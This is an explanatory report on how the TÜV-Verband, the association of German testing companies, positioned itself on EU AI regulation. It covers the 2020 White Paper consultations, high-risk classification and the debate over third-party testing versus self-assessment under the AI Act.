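# The TÜV-Verband's response to the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on artificial intelligence

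## The TÜV-Verband and the Commission's two consultations of 2020

The TÜV-Verband is the association of Germany's TÜV companies, which test, inspect and certify technical products and installations. In 2020 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, was preparing rules for artificial intelligence and asked the public for comment twice. The first consultation was on its White Paper of 19 February, a policy paper with options for regulation. The second, in the summer, was on an Inception Impact Assessment, the short outline that the Commission publishes before it studies a planned law in full. The Commission published its draft of the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Both consultations touched on whether the maker of a risky AI system may vouch for it alone or an outside body must test it first, which directly affects the TÜV companies' business.

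### A trade association of testing companies

TÜV stands for Technischer Überwachungsverein, or technical inspection association. After a boiler exploded at a Mannheim brewery in January 1865, twenty boiler owners in Baden jointly arranged regular inspections of their boilers, though no law required this. Companies in this tradition now inspect cars, lifts, industrial plants and medical devices, among other things. Most of them belong to three large groups, TÜV SÜD, TÜV NORD and TÜV Rheinland; TÜV Thüringen and TÜV Saarland are smaller and independent.

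The TÜV-Verband, the association of the TÜV companies, used to be called VdTÜV, for Verband der TÜV, and both names were in use shortly before 2020. The European Transport Safety Council still uses the old name in *Members*, its undated page about its member organisations. That page gives the TÜV companies a combined turnover of around 5 billion euros and a workforce of over 45,000. In Germany they carry out 10 million periodic vehicle inspections and around 1.4 million driving tests a year.

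Whoever needs a test usually pays for it. Drivers pay for vehicle inspections, manufacturers for product certificates, and operators for safety checks on their plants. Some tests are required by law, while others are voluntary, as when a company buys a test mark because its customers trust it. TÜV Rheinland, a member of the TÜV-Verband, had revenue of 2.98 billion euros in 2025, of which industrial services and cybersecurity brought in 28.5%, mobility 27%, products 24.9%, and services for people and businesses the rest. These figures do not separate compulsory tests from voluntary ones, so they cannot be used to estimate what a new testing duty for AI would be worth.

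The association represents testing companies and is led by their managers, but does no testing itself. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, 2024) gives addresses at TÜV SÜD, TÜV NORD and TÜV Rheinland for the chair of the board and both deputies. The equivalent entry for Bavaria, the Bayerischer Landtag's *Auszug aus dem Bayerischen Lobbyregister* (2024), describes the members' services as independent and neutral, and lists advice and training alongside testing and certification.

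The association has since been open about whose interest it represents on AI. The Bundestag's register entry *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act* (2025) lists the association's aims as a high level of protection and a working single market that rests on independent third-party tests. In another entry, *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), which concerns a later proposal to amend the Act, the association says it follows the negotiations from the viewpoint of independent testing bodies. Both entries came years after the consultations, but the association already consisted of testing companies in 2020.

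### What EU product law asks of a manufacturer

The Commission's plans for AI drew on the New Legislative Framework of 2008, the EU's common system of product law for toys, machinery, lifts and many other goods.

Under this framework, the law lays down only general essential requirements, such as that a toy must not endanger a child's health. European standards organisations then set out the technical details in harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer who takes another technical route has to show that it leads to the same level of safety.

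Before the product goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, the procedure that checks whether it meets the legal requirements. Under internal control, the manufacturer itself tests the product, compiles the technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, with no outside check. Stricter procedures involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task and reported ("notified") to the Commission. Notified bodies are often private companies that compete for customers, and the manufacturer pays their fees. One of them is TÜV SÜD's product testing company, whose number, 0123, appears next to the CE marking on many medical devices. A CE marking without a number usually means that only the manufacturer assessed the product.

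The procedure depends on the product. Under the EU's toy safety directive of 2009, a manufacturer can use internal control if harmonised standards cover all the relevant hazards and the manufacturer has applied them. Otherwise, a notified body has to examine a specimen of the toy. Under medical device law, the procedure depends on the device's risk class, so the maker of a simple wheelchair can declare conformity without a notified body, but the maker of a pacemaker needs one.

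For a testing company, the difference is commercial as well as technical. Manufacturers don't have to hire one under internal control, but every product that needs a notified body brings one of those bodies a paying customer. The TÜV-Verband calls the overall framework the foundation for safe products and fair competition in *Akkreditierungs-Readiness als Voraussetzung für einen funktionierenden EU-Binnenmarkt* (2026), its position paper on the framework's current revision. It also wants the revision to deal with accreditation, the official confirmation that a testing body is competent.

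### The White Paper and its public consultation

One half of the White Paper, the European Commission's *Weißbuch zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2020) in its German version, dealt with research, skills and investment. The other half dealt with regulation. The Commission proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems, those whose possible harm to safety or rights justifies the burden, and suggested picking them out by sector and use together. The requirements would concern:

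- the data used for training,
- the keeping of records and data,
- information for users,
- robustness and accuracy,
- human oversight,
- remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, for which the Commission considered specific rules.

Providers of other systems could join a voluntary labelling scheme, whose rules would bind them once they had joined.

The Commission proposed that high-risk AI systems undergo a conformity assessment before they reached the market. This could involve testing, inspection or certification, possibly with checks of the algorithms and their data sets. Where existing law already required a product to pass an assessment, the AI checks would become part of it. A system that kept learning after its sale might need to be assessed more than once. The Commission wrote that member states could entrust the assessments to notified bodies, and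 it also wanted testing centres able to audit AI systems independently. This was promising for the TÜV companies, but the White Paper only set out options and did not bind the Commission when it drafted the law.

The public could comment from 19 February to 14 June 2020. The European Commission's (2020) questionnaire had three sections, on measures to support AI, options for regulation, and safety and liability. Respondents ticked set answers and could add comments in text boxes and upload a position paper. One question was about enforcement, and its set answers included self-assessment before a system goes on the market, an external conformity assessment before it does, market surveillance afterwards, and a combination of checks before and after.

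The Commission gave two counts of the replies. Its summary gives over 1,250, including position papers sent in on their own. AENEAS, an electronics industry association that had taken part, included parts of that summary in its notice *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020). The Commission's explanatory memorandum to its April 2021 proposal gives 1,215 contributions, probably because it leaves out most of the separate papers. The memorandum breaks them down as follows.

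| Respondents | Contributions |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 406 |
| Companies and business associations | 352 |
| Civil society (NGOs, trade unions, consumer organisations) | 160 |
| Academic and research institutions | 152 |
| Public authorities | 73 |
| Others | 72 |

Companies sent 222 of the 352 business replies, and associations sent the other 130. A reply from the TÜV-Verband would be among those from associations. Consumer organisations sent nine replies.

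According to the Commission's summary, 42% of respondents wanted a new regulatory framework for AI, another 33% thought existing laws might need changing, and 3% considered current law fully sufficient. Respondents were more divided on whether new compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk applications, with 43% agreeing and 30% disagreeing. The Commission later described respondents as largely in favour of regulatory intervention, which is accurate if the 33% who were open to amending existing laws are included.

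The enforcement figures matter most for the testing companies, but they are harder to interpret. Of the respondents, 62% supported a combination of checks before and after market entry, 28% supported external conformity assessment of high-risk applications, 21% supported self-assessment beforehand, and 3% supported market surveillance alone. The shares add up to more than 100%, so respondents must have been able to choose several answers. The combined option does not specify whether the provider or a notified body does the check beforehand. Only the 28% and 21% figures distinguish between the two, and the gap between them is modest.

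The respondents were also not a representative sample of the public, since they had chosen to take part. A representative survey of January 2020, cited in the legal paper *Die Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz*, may be a better guide to opinion in Germany. It found that a majority favoured a special testing body for AI, along with state regulation. AENEAS reports that 76% of respondents to the consultation rated world-class testing facilities as important or very important, but that question came from the part on research and investment. It concerned places where developers try out new technology, not certification.

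### The Inception Impact Assessment

On 23 July 2020, less than six weeks after the first consultation had closed, the Commission published its Inception Impact Assessment and took comments until 10 September. Agence Europe (2020), a Brussels news service, counted four possible avenues, from the status quo to binding criteria for all applications. The Commission's own numbering runs from 0 to 4, because it added the possibility of mixing them:

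- **Option 0:** no change in EU policy. Existing laws continue to apply.
- **Option 1:** "soft law", meaning that the EU encourages industry to regulate itself and passes no new act.
- **Option 2:** an EU law that sets up a voluntary labelling scheme.
- **Option 3:** an EU law with mandatory requirements, in one of three widths. Option 3a would cover only a specific category of applications, such as remote biometric identification; 3b would cover high-risk applications; 3c would cover all AI applications.
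- **Option 4:** a combination of these, according to the level of risk.

The options would affect a testing company's business very differently. Options 0 and 1 would create no new duty to have anything tested. A label under Option 2 might bring in business, but only from providers who wanted one. Option 3 would give the widest scope for compulsory assessments, especially in its last version, but even then providers might be allowed to carry out the assessments themselves under internal control. The Commission also left open whether enforcement should take place before market entry, after it, or both.

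Other German associations responded, and their replies are easy to find. Bitkom (2020), the digital industry association, welcomed the open consultation and sent comments under the names of its AI specialist and the head of its Brussels office. The federation of consumer organisations, vzbv, replied with an eight-page statement, *A European Legal Act laying down Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), calling for the resources and legal powers to audit AI systems effectively at all times.

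### The record of the association's submissions

Ten web searches, in German and English and under both of the TÜV-Verband's names, found no reply from the association to the White Paper or the Inception Impact Assessment, and no proof that it filed either. The title, date, length, form, signatory and demands of any reply are therefore unknown. The association may still have replied, and it would be surprising if a body with its interests had not. The searches did not cover the two most likely places to find a reply: the complete set of White Paper replies, which the Commission offers for download on its results page, *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and the Commission's online portal for comments on planned laws.

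The German lobby register offers no evidence from 2020, because the association's first entry dates from 6 January 2022, according to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). The earliest of the association's texts on the AI Act found in the searches is the TÜV-Verband's *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog für die öffentliche Anhörung am 26. September 2022* (2022), an eleven-page statement for a Bundestag hearing. It answers questions put to the association in the debate over the April 2021 proposal, seventeen months after that proposal was published, so it is not evidence of what the association wanted in 2020.

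The TÜV-Verband was already asking for its members to test digital systems a year before the White Paper. In February 2019 its president, Michael Fübi, called for a safety concept for the digital functions of modern vehicles and wanted the TÜV companies to test driver-assistance systems as well, according to Auto-Medienportal's *TÜV will auch Fahrer-Assistenzsysteme prüfen* (2019). Fübi cited a survey of just over 1,000 people by the polling institute Forsa, in which 67% thought that automated functions should be part of the periodic vehicle inspection and 28% thought such a test unnecessary. But his request concerned cars, which have been subject to compulsory inspection for decades, and compulsory testing of AI in recruitment or lending would go much further.

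## Which AI systems should count as high risk

Under the White Paper, only high-risk AI systems would have to meet the new mandatory requirements. The definition of high risk would therefore affect whether some dangerous systems escaped those requirements and whether makers of harmless software bore needless costs. It also mattered to the testing companies because it limited how much compulsory AI testing there could be.

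### The White Paper's two-part test

Under the Commission's test, an AI system would normally be high-risk only if both the typical activities of its sector and its particular use within that sector made significant risks likely.

The law was to contain a complete list of risky sectors, which would be reviewed periodically. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control and the courts. It added the criterion of use because much of what happens in these sectors is harmless. A fault in a hospital's appointment software, for instance, would not normally justify legislation. The Commission suggested judging a use by whether it could have legal or similarly significant effects on the rights of those affected, put them at risk of injury, death or significant damage, or have effects they could not reasonably avoid.

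Some uses would count as high-risk in any sector. The Commission named recruitment and other uses that affect workers' rights, along with remote biometric identification and other intrusive surveillance. It was also open to adding specific uses that affect consumers. All other AI systems would remain under existing law, such as data protection and product safety rules.

The Commission tied duties to risk to keep them proportionate, so that companies, especially small ones, would not be burdened more than the danger warranted. Proportionality alone does not settle how many risk levels a law needs. The White Paper used only two, with a system facing either all of the mandatory requirements or none. The Commission noted that Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body advising the federal government, had called for five levels, from no regulation of the most harmless systems to a complete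 ban on the most dangerous.

### Objections from industry, consumers and a think tank

Bitkom (2020) saw no general need for a law specifically on AI, but in its comments of 12 June it accepted that combining sector and use could be a reasonable way to keep strict rules proportionate. It argued that a test based on sectors alone might cover far too much, and that judging individual uses across the whole economy would be complicated and bureaucratic. Its main complaint was that the combined test was vague, because the Commission had not defined "significant" risk and digitisation was blurring the borders between sectors. Bitkom thought most applications were not critical even in the listed sectors, and wanted the Commission to drop the sector list if it could not find clear criteria for it.

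The association also wanted the Commission to compare each use of AI with the alternative of not using it. This is a fair point, because if software finds tumours on scans more reliably than doctors do and an assessment delays it by a year, patients go without the better detection for that year. It is a weaker reason for leaving the software out of the high-risk class, because high-risk software could still be used, and software that does better on average may still fail badly for some groups of patients. Bitkom raised the same question about recruitment, where the comparison would be with human recruiters, who also discriminate.

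The consumer federation vzbv, in comments dated 11 May 2020, found the test too narrow. It saw no reason to exempt a dangerous application because its sector was missing from a list. Its examples included insurance, discrimination in online shopping and digital assistants. It also described a patent held by the accommodation platform Airbnb for analysing users' personalities from online data to judge their trustworthiness. A wrong rating could shut someone out of a market, but accommodation was not among the Commission's example sectors.

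vzbv also wanted the law to take a wider view of harm. The Commission's criteria dealt with effects on individuals and companies, but software that charges single parents slightly more might cost each of them little and the group as a whole a great deal. A provider would find such a total hard to estimate before sale, however, since it depends on how many people end up using the software. The federation also asked for several levels of risk, with stricter requirements at each level. That would go some way towards meeting Bitkom's worry about costs as well, because a moderately risky system could then have light duties instead of all of them or none.

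A vague boundary causes a further problem if companies have to apply it to their own products. Gasparotti and Harta (2020), of the Freiburg think tank cep, warned in *Europäische Strategie zur künstlichen Intelligenz* that without a precise definition of "high-risk", companies would have an incentive to play down the risks of their applications to avoid the stricter rules. They were writing on 11 February about a draft that had become public in January, but their warning also applies to the published version, which likewise combined sensitive sectors with an abstract description of risk and still left "significant" undefined.

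Gasparotti and Harta preferred the clarity of another option in the draft, which would have set requirements only for public authorities. Everyone would have known whether the rules applied to them, but private companies would have had no new duties. They acknowledged that a risk-based law could flexibly cover dangerous applications in the private sector too. In its later brief on the published White Paper, cep listed the risk-based approach as an advantage.

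### Article 6 of the April 2021 proposal

In its April 2021 proposal, the Commission dropped the combined test of sector and use. Under Article 6, a system instead counts as high risk if it meets either of two sets of conditions.

For products, the proposal relies on Annex II, a list of EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and if the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The annex lists twelve laws under the New Legislative Framework, including those on machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. It also lists laws on cars, aircraft, trains and ships, but the proposal's requirements would not apply directly to AI systems in those products. The Commission left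 most vehicles to their own legislation, although it had used transport as an example sector in 2020.

The other route is Annex III, which lists particular uses in eight areas:

- biometric identification and categorisation,
- critical infrastructure,
- education and vocational training,
- employment,
- essential services, such as credit and social benefits,
- law enforcement,
- migration, asylum and border control,
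- the courts and democratic processes.

A listed use counts as high-risk without any further estimate of how dangerous it is. The Commission could later add uses, but only within the eight areas. When adding one, it would have to consider, among other criteria, whether the system could harm many people.

The new test met several of the objections from 2020. Bitkom and cep were mainly concerned about clarity, and a list of named uses is clearer than "significant risk". The proposal also has more than two levels, as vzbv had wanted. It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring by public authorities, and for some other systems it requires only openness, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot. But Annex III does not include insurance or online shopping, two of vzbv's examples. The criteria for extending the list also leave out the benefits of using AI, which Bitkom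 wanted the Commission to weigh. Companies can still play down risk to some extent, because a system's class depends largely on the purpose its provider states for it.

### Three systems under both tests

A lift's safety controller, a CV-screening tool and a connected toy show how far the two tests differ.

| AI system | White Paper | April 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety controller in a lift | Unclear, depends on the sector | High-risk |
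| CV-screening tool | High-risk | High-risk |
| Connected toy | Probably not high-risk | Depends on the AI's function and the toy's conformity assessment |

Suppose that an AI system decides when a lift must stop and whether its doors may open. A fault could kill someone, so the controller meets the White Paper's criterion of use. Whether it meets the sector criterion is less clear, because lifts fit the Commission's examples only if they count as transport. The test also depended on where a system operates, so the same controller might be high-risk in a hospital but not in a block of flats. Article 6 avoids this problem. It makes the controller high-risk in any building, because the controller is a safety component and the lifts directive, which is listed in Annex II, requires a notified body for every new lift.

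The CV-screening tool is high-risk under both tests. The Commission wanted to treat recruitment as high-risk in every sector, and Annex III lists software that screens or filters job applications. Such a tool is unlikely to injure anyone, but it can keep people from getting a job and may discriminate against whole groups of applicants. Product safety law does not deal with these harms, so the proposal needed a separate list of uses.

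The toy is the hardest of the three to classify. Under the White Paper, it would not meet the sector criterion for high risk, however dangerous it was, unless the Commission made an exception for it as a consumer product. Yet elsewhere the White Paper shows that the Commission was aware of the problem. It describes a children's smartwatch that does no direct harm but whose poor security could give someone access to the child.

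Under the April 2021 proposal, AI in toys covered by the toy safety directive, which is listed in Annex II, is high risk only if it meets two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of the toy or the toy itself, and the toy must require an outside assessment. Software that stops a toy vehicle before it hits a child would probably qualify as a safety component, while a doll's speech software might not. The 2009 directive exempts toys from outside assessment if their makers have followed harmonised standards covering all the hazards. A literal reading of Article 6 could therefore put two identical toys in different risk classes.

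Article 43 of the proposal suggests a wider reading. It would let manufacturers of high-risk products use such an exemption only if they also followed standards for the AI requirements. That condition would have little purpose if following the product standards already took their products out of the high-risk class. The proposal does not clearly resolve the conflict.

### The TÜV-Verband's criticism of 2022 and 2023

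The TÜV-Verband's statements of 2022 and 2023 show where it agreed with the April 2021 proposal, though they came too late to influence it.

The association accepts that duties should increase with risk. In his 2023 article *Making AI Regulation Ambitious and Future-Proof*, Johannes Kröhnert, who headed the association's Brussels office, called the risk-based approach correct but the classification rules inadequate. He said the dangers of high-risk systems include harm to life and health, fundamental rights and the environment. The proposed AI Act covers health and rights, but it does not allow a use to be added to Annex III for environmental harm alone.

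In its September 2022 statement to the Bundestag, the TÜV-Verband pointed out that interacting AI systems can create risks that none of them has alone. The association wanted to base classification on the combined risk and move systems to a higher class where necessary. The Commission's AI Act proposal has no special rule for such combinations.

The proposal comes close to the association's view on who should classify systems. Kröhnert wanted lawmakers to set clear criteria and not leave the decision to providers, and under the proposal a use listed in Annex III is high-risk whatever its provider thinks. He was criticising a later change sought by the European Parliament, which in June 2023 wanted systems in the listed areas to count as high-risk only if they posed a significant risk. Providers would have judged this themselves, and he feared misjudgements, much as cep's analysts had feared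 them in 2020. But his account leaves out the safeguard that a provider who considered such a system harmless would have had to notify the national authority, which could object within three months.

The TÜV-Verband also had a commercial reason to want a wide high-risk class. Its *Stellungnahme zu AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen* (2023) called for compulsory certification of high-risk systems by notified bodies.

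The TÜV-Verband's complaint about consumer products still has some merit. In 2023, Kröhnert argued that most consumer goods, including toys and smart home devices, fell outside the high-risk class because the route for products covers only those that an outside body already has to test, such as lifts and pressure vessels. He called this a major regulatory gap. The April 2021 proposal relies on older decisions about which products need outside testing, and lawmakers made many of those decisions before such products contained AI. A doll that needed only the manufacturer's internal control may need more scrutiny once it can talk to a child. But Kröhnert overstates the gap for toys. A toy needs a notified body if standards do not cover its hazards, and standards are most likely to be missing for new hazards such as those from AI.

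## Who should check a high-risk AI system: an independent body or its provider

Someone has to check that a high-risk AI system meets the requirements. The provider knows the system best but also wants to sell it. An independent body has less to gain from the sale, but its checks cost money and take time, and in 2020 few testing bodies had much experience with AI.

### Prior assessment in the White Paper

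The European Commission's White Paper proposed an "objective" conformity assessment for all providers, wherever they had their headquarters. Companies outside the EU could use a testing body in their own country if the EU had agreed to recognise that country's tests. If a system failed the assessment, for example because of its training data, the provider would have to correct the fault and might have to retrain the system in the EU. The Commission suggested that small companies get help from Digital Innovation Hubs, which advise businesses on new technology.

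The Commission also thought that a check before sale was poorly suited to verifying some duties, such as informing users. It wanted national authorities to be able to test systems after release too, because risks to fundamental rights depend on where and how people use a system.

The word "objective" suggested outside testing, and the Commission added that independent assessment would increase trust. But it did not rule out internal control, one of the existing procedures it planned to build on, and it mentioned notified bodies only as a possibility.

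### The case for independent testing

The TÜV-Verband's *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog* (2022), written two years after the consultations, argues in detail for outside testing. The association wanted a notified body to examine every high-risk AI system before sale, including systems in public services. The Commission and the consumer federation vzbv had already used some of its arguments in 2020.

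A provider that assesses its own system has a conflict of interest, because a bad result delays its sales. The TÜV-Verband wrote that a notified body has no such conflict, because it neither develops nor uses the system and the state monitors its independence. It added that, in its members' experience with other products, manufacturers often lack the skills or equipment for a full test.

The claim that notified bodies have no conflict of interest goes too far, because they compete for the providers who pay them, and a strict tester may lose customers to a lenient one. A notified body still gains much less from any single approval than the provider does, and it could lose its designation for careless work. Outside testing therefore reduces the conflict, but how much depends on how closely the authorities supervise the testers. The point about skills probably holds for small providers but is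 less convincing for the largest AI developers, which have many machine-learning specialists of their own.

The association also argued from precedent, seeing no reason to treat dangerous AI more leniently than lifts and many medical devices, which a notified body must assess. But EU product law also lets manufacturers assess a great many products themselves. Another of the association's examples, the 2022 draft of the Cyber Resilience Act, would have let the makers of most connected products assess their own security. The precedent supports outside tests for the most dangerous products, but it is debatable whether software that screens job applications is one of them.

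In a November 2020 paper on certification, Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, proposed that the need for outside certification depend on how much harm a system could do to life and other legally protected interests, and on how far people could still intervene. Under this approach, software that ranks applicants for a recruiter to review might need less outside scrutiny than software that rejects them automatically. In its demand, the TÜV-Verband made no such distinction among high-risk systems.

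Supporters also expected independent tests to win public trust. In its 2020 comments, vzbv wrote that many consumers rightly distrusted AI because they could not see how it reached decisions. vzbv thought effective control by "independent auditors" would encourage them to use AI. The TÜV-Verband later argued that such tests would make "AI made in Europe" a promise of quality and help companies sell their products.

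Bitkom (2020) doubted that a lack of trust was the main obstacle to AI adoption and put more weight on expected costs and legal uncertainty. At the time, only 6% of German companies with more than 20 employees used AI. Bitkom and vzbv were partly discussing different groups, since vzbv was concerned with consumers and Bitkom with companies deciding whether to adopt AI. Neither showed that a certificate changes how much anyone uses AI. A certificate based on a shallow test could even do harm by making users less careful.

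Systems that change after release are a problem for any test before sale. A notified body might approve a diagnostic tool in March, and the hospital might be using a different version by June. The Commission raised the possibility of repeated assessments in the White Paper. In 2022, the Czech presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, wanted to remove the duty to carry out a new assessment after each substantial modification from the draft law. The TÜV-Verband defended the duty and pointed out that existing product law already used the idea.

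Frequent outside assessments would slow useful corrections as well as dangerous changes. A provider can test each new version during development, which no notified body could do for all its customers. It would be more practical for a notified body to examine how the provider controls changes and to reassess the system when a change is large. That requires a clear definition of a substantial modification, which vzbv also called for in 2022.

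### Costs, bottlenecks and missing test methods

The sharpest criticism in the 2020 consultation came from two affiliated think tanks. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Response to the Public Consultation for the European Commission's White Paper* (2020) warned that a restrictive assessment system would put Europe further behind the United States and China in AI. In *Response to the European Commission's Consultation on the White Paper*, Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation called the planned checks "onerous and counterproductive" and wanted proportionate rules that limited the cost of using AI.

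These objections apply to compulsory checks in general, including a provider's own. The extra cost of using an outside body is a narrower question. In the explanatory memorandum to its April 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that verification could cost the supplier of a high-risk system 3,000 to 7,500 euros. It put the price of an average system at about 170,000 euros, so verification would cost roughly 2% to 4% of that. A large provider could easily afford this, but a start-up with few customers might not, especially if it had to repeat the assessment. The TÜV-Verband later proposed public funding for small companies, which would help them but would also mean that taxpayers paid part of its members' fees.

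Delay may be a bigger problem than fees. Bitkom asked the Commission to avoid bottlenecks in enforcement. Medical devices faced one after the EU tightened its rules for them in 2017, because too few notified bodies had the capacity to reassess everything on the market in time. In 2023, the EU extended the deadlines by several years to prevent shortages. A similar backlog for AI would delay good systems along with bad ones. The risk would be greatest at the start, when many providers would need their first certificate and few bodies would be designated to issue one.

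Testers also need criteria to test against. According to TÜV Austria's *Requirements and Proposed Solutions for the Assessment of AI Systems* (2023), the testing company launched the world's first test catalogue for AI applications in 2020. But one company's catalogue is not an agreed standard, and testers using different catalogues might disagree about the same system. The TÜV-Verband acknowledged part of the problem in 2022, when it wrote that lawmakers and standards bodies still had work to do before testers could turn ethical principles into practical tests.

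The European Parliament wanted providers of foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots, to assess these models internally, arguing that outside bodies lacked the expertise. In its *Empfehlungen zu den AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen* (2023), the TÜV-Verband made the good point that a lack of test tools hampers every kind of assessment, including the provider's own. It asked for transition periods in which to develop standards and tests.

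A poor test can still mislead customers more when a notified body carries it out, because the body's certificate gives the test more authority. When a provider tests its own system, customers at least know that nobody else has vouched for it. This is a reason to wait for better methods before making outside tests compulsory, but not to give up on outside tests.

### Commercial interest and the position of vzbv

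The TÜV-Verband has a commercial interest in compulsory tests, which is a reason to be careful with its strongest claims, such as that only compulsory tests by notified bodies can ensure the necessary level of safety. This interest does not make its arguments wrong, and its opponents had interests too, since many of Bitkom's members would have had to pay for the tests.

The position of vzbv is useful here because the federation does not sell tests. In 2020 it called for audits at all times, which went beyond a single check before sale. vzbv (2021) then asked lawmakers to provide more opportunities for independent assessment of high-risk systems, arguing that people may not notice when an opaque system discriminates against them. An applicant rejected by software usually cannot see how it treated other applicants, so someone with access to the system has to check for discrimination.

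But vzbv asked for less than the TÜV-Verband did. Its *Compliance with AI-rules* (2022) proposed that providers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III could choose whether to involve an outside body if they met all the relevant harmonised standards, and would have to involve one if they did not. It also proposed lower fees for small and medium-sized providers, and a right for any provider to have its system tested voluntarily. This is a sensible middle position, because it concentrates outside tests where there is no agreed standard for the provider to follow. Its weakness is that a provider could wrongly claim to have followed the standards, and no outsider would check that claim before sale.

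### The PIP breast implants

The hardest case for supporters of notified bodies to explain involves TÜV Rheinland, a member of the TÜV-Verband. TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. It had certified PIP's quality system, the procedures by which a manufacturer controls its design and production. Many of the implants contained cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel.

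Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times and announced every visit in advance. It did not inspect the company's business records or have any implants tested. PIP concealed the industrial silicone from the auditors. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, and in 2013 a French court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison.

TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the law at the time to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They did have to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had done enough, and in May 2021 an appeal court in Paris found that it had been negligent.

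The PIP implant case weakens the argument that an outside body guarantees safety. TÜV Rheinland had no part in making the implants, yet it missed a fraud that went on for years. Internal control would not have protected the women either, since the manufacturer committed the fraud. The case supports stricter outside checks and inspections by authorities after sale more than it supports leaving manufacturers to check themselves. The EU drew a similar conclusion, and its 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

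An AI provider could deceive a notified body in much the same way, by documenting one set of training data and using another. A tester who only reads the documentation would not notice. For this reason, it makes sense that the TÜV-Verband demanded access to source code and training data in 2023, although providers would then have to trust an outside company with their trade secrets. The association replied that testing bodies already have strict confidentiality duties.

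The TÜV-Verband also wanted authorities to have more staff and money for market surveillance, with fixed numbers of spot checks. Its response relies mainly on accreditation to ensure that testers are competent, but accreditation does not change who pays them. In June 2026, the TÜV-Verband described accreditation as a pillar of the EU's product rules.

### Article 43 of the April 2021 proposal

In the European Commission's *Gesetz über Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), the German version of the April 2021 proposal, Article 43 determines who checks a high-risk system. The answer depends on how the system came to be high-risk:

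1. **Products under the New Legislative Framework.** The provider follows the procedure that already applies to the product, and the AI requirements become part of it. The notified body that examines a new lift would also examine its AI safety controller.
2. **Biometric identification and categorisation.** A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards, or specifications that the Commission has issued in their place, can choose between internal control and a notified body. Otherwise, it must use a notified body. If the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority takes over the notified body's role.
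3. **The other seven areas of Annex III.** The provider uses internal control. A company selling CV-screening software, for instance, would check its own quality system, technical documentation and development process.

A substantial modification would require a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, the Commission made an exception for changes that the provider had planned and documented at the first assessment. The exception would spare providers a new assessment after every update, but it makes the quality of the first one more important.

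The Commission relied on internal control because, it said, the rules were new, the industry was changing quickly and expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. It also noted that professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with the risks, such as discrimination, in most of the listed areas. It therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" and planned to combine internal control with strong enforcement after sale.

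These reasons support internal control for the first few years, but they support it less strongly as a permanent solution, since testing bodies will gain little experience with recruitment or credit software if no provider has to hire them. The Commission left itself the option of later requiring notified bodies in the other seven areas without a new law, after considering how well internal control had worked and whether enough notified bodies were available.

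The proposal fell far short of the TÜV-Verband's later demand. It gave notified bodies a new compulsory role in only one of the eight areas, and even there, providers could opt out by following harmonised standards. For products, notified bodies would mostly gain extra work on goods they already examined. In its 2022 statement, which refers to an earlier one from August 2021, the association called the approach inadequate and proposed deleting internal control from Article 43(1)(a). Taken literally, that change would have affected only biometric systems, because the rule for the other seven areas is in Article 43(2).

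### The adopted AI Act and the 2026 amendments

In their negotiating positions, the Council and the European Parliament both kept internal control for most of the listed uses. The TÜV-Verband rejected this again in July 2023. It supported the Parliament's plan to limit certificates to four years because AI systems have short product cycles and may continue to learn.

The EU's 2024 AI Act kept the division in Article 43. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) explains when a provider must carry out an assessment and how harmonised standards help it show compliance. The association got its four-year limit for certificates in the listed areas, but this matters little where providers need no certificate. It did not get the wide access to source code it wanted. Lawmakers also did not adopt its suggestion to require notified bodies to test the riskiest foundation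 models. The Commission kept its power to extend outside assessment later.

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products, mainly because standards and other preparations were late. The amendments kept internal control in the seven areas. Testing companies could lose some work because of the delay. Providers of biometric systems must use a notified body while there are no harmonised standards to follow, but the standards may be ready by the time the rules apply, and many providers could then choose internal control.

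The specific requests in the association's current lobby register entry, which the Bundestag published on 27 May 2026, are about putting the AI Act into practice. The entry does not mention the amendments, for which the association has a separate entry. The association wants the authorities to extend existing designations for medical devices and other products to cover AI, so that testing bodies do not have to go through the process twice. The Commission had proposed something similar in its draft of the amendments, with a single application for bodies seeking designation under both the AI Act and a product law.
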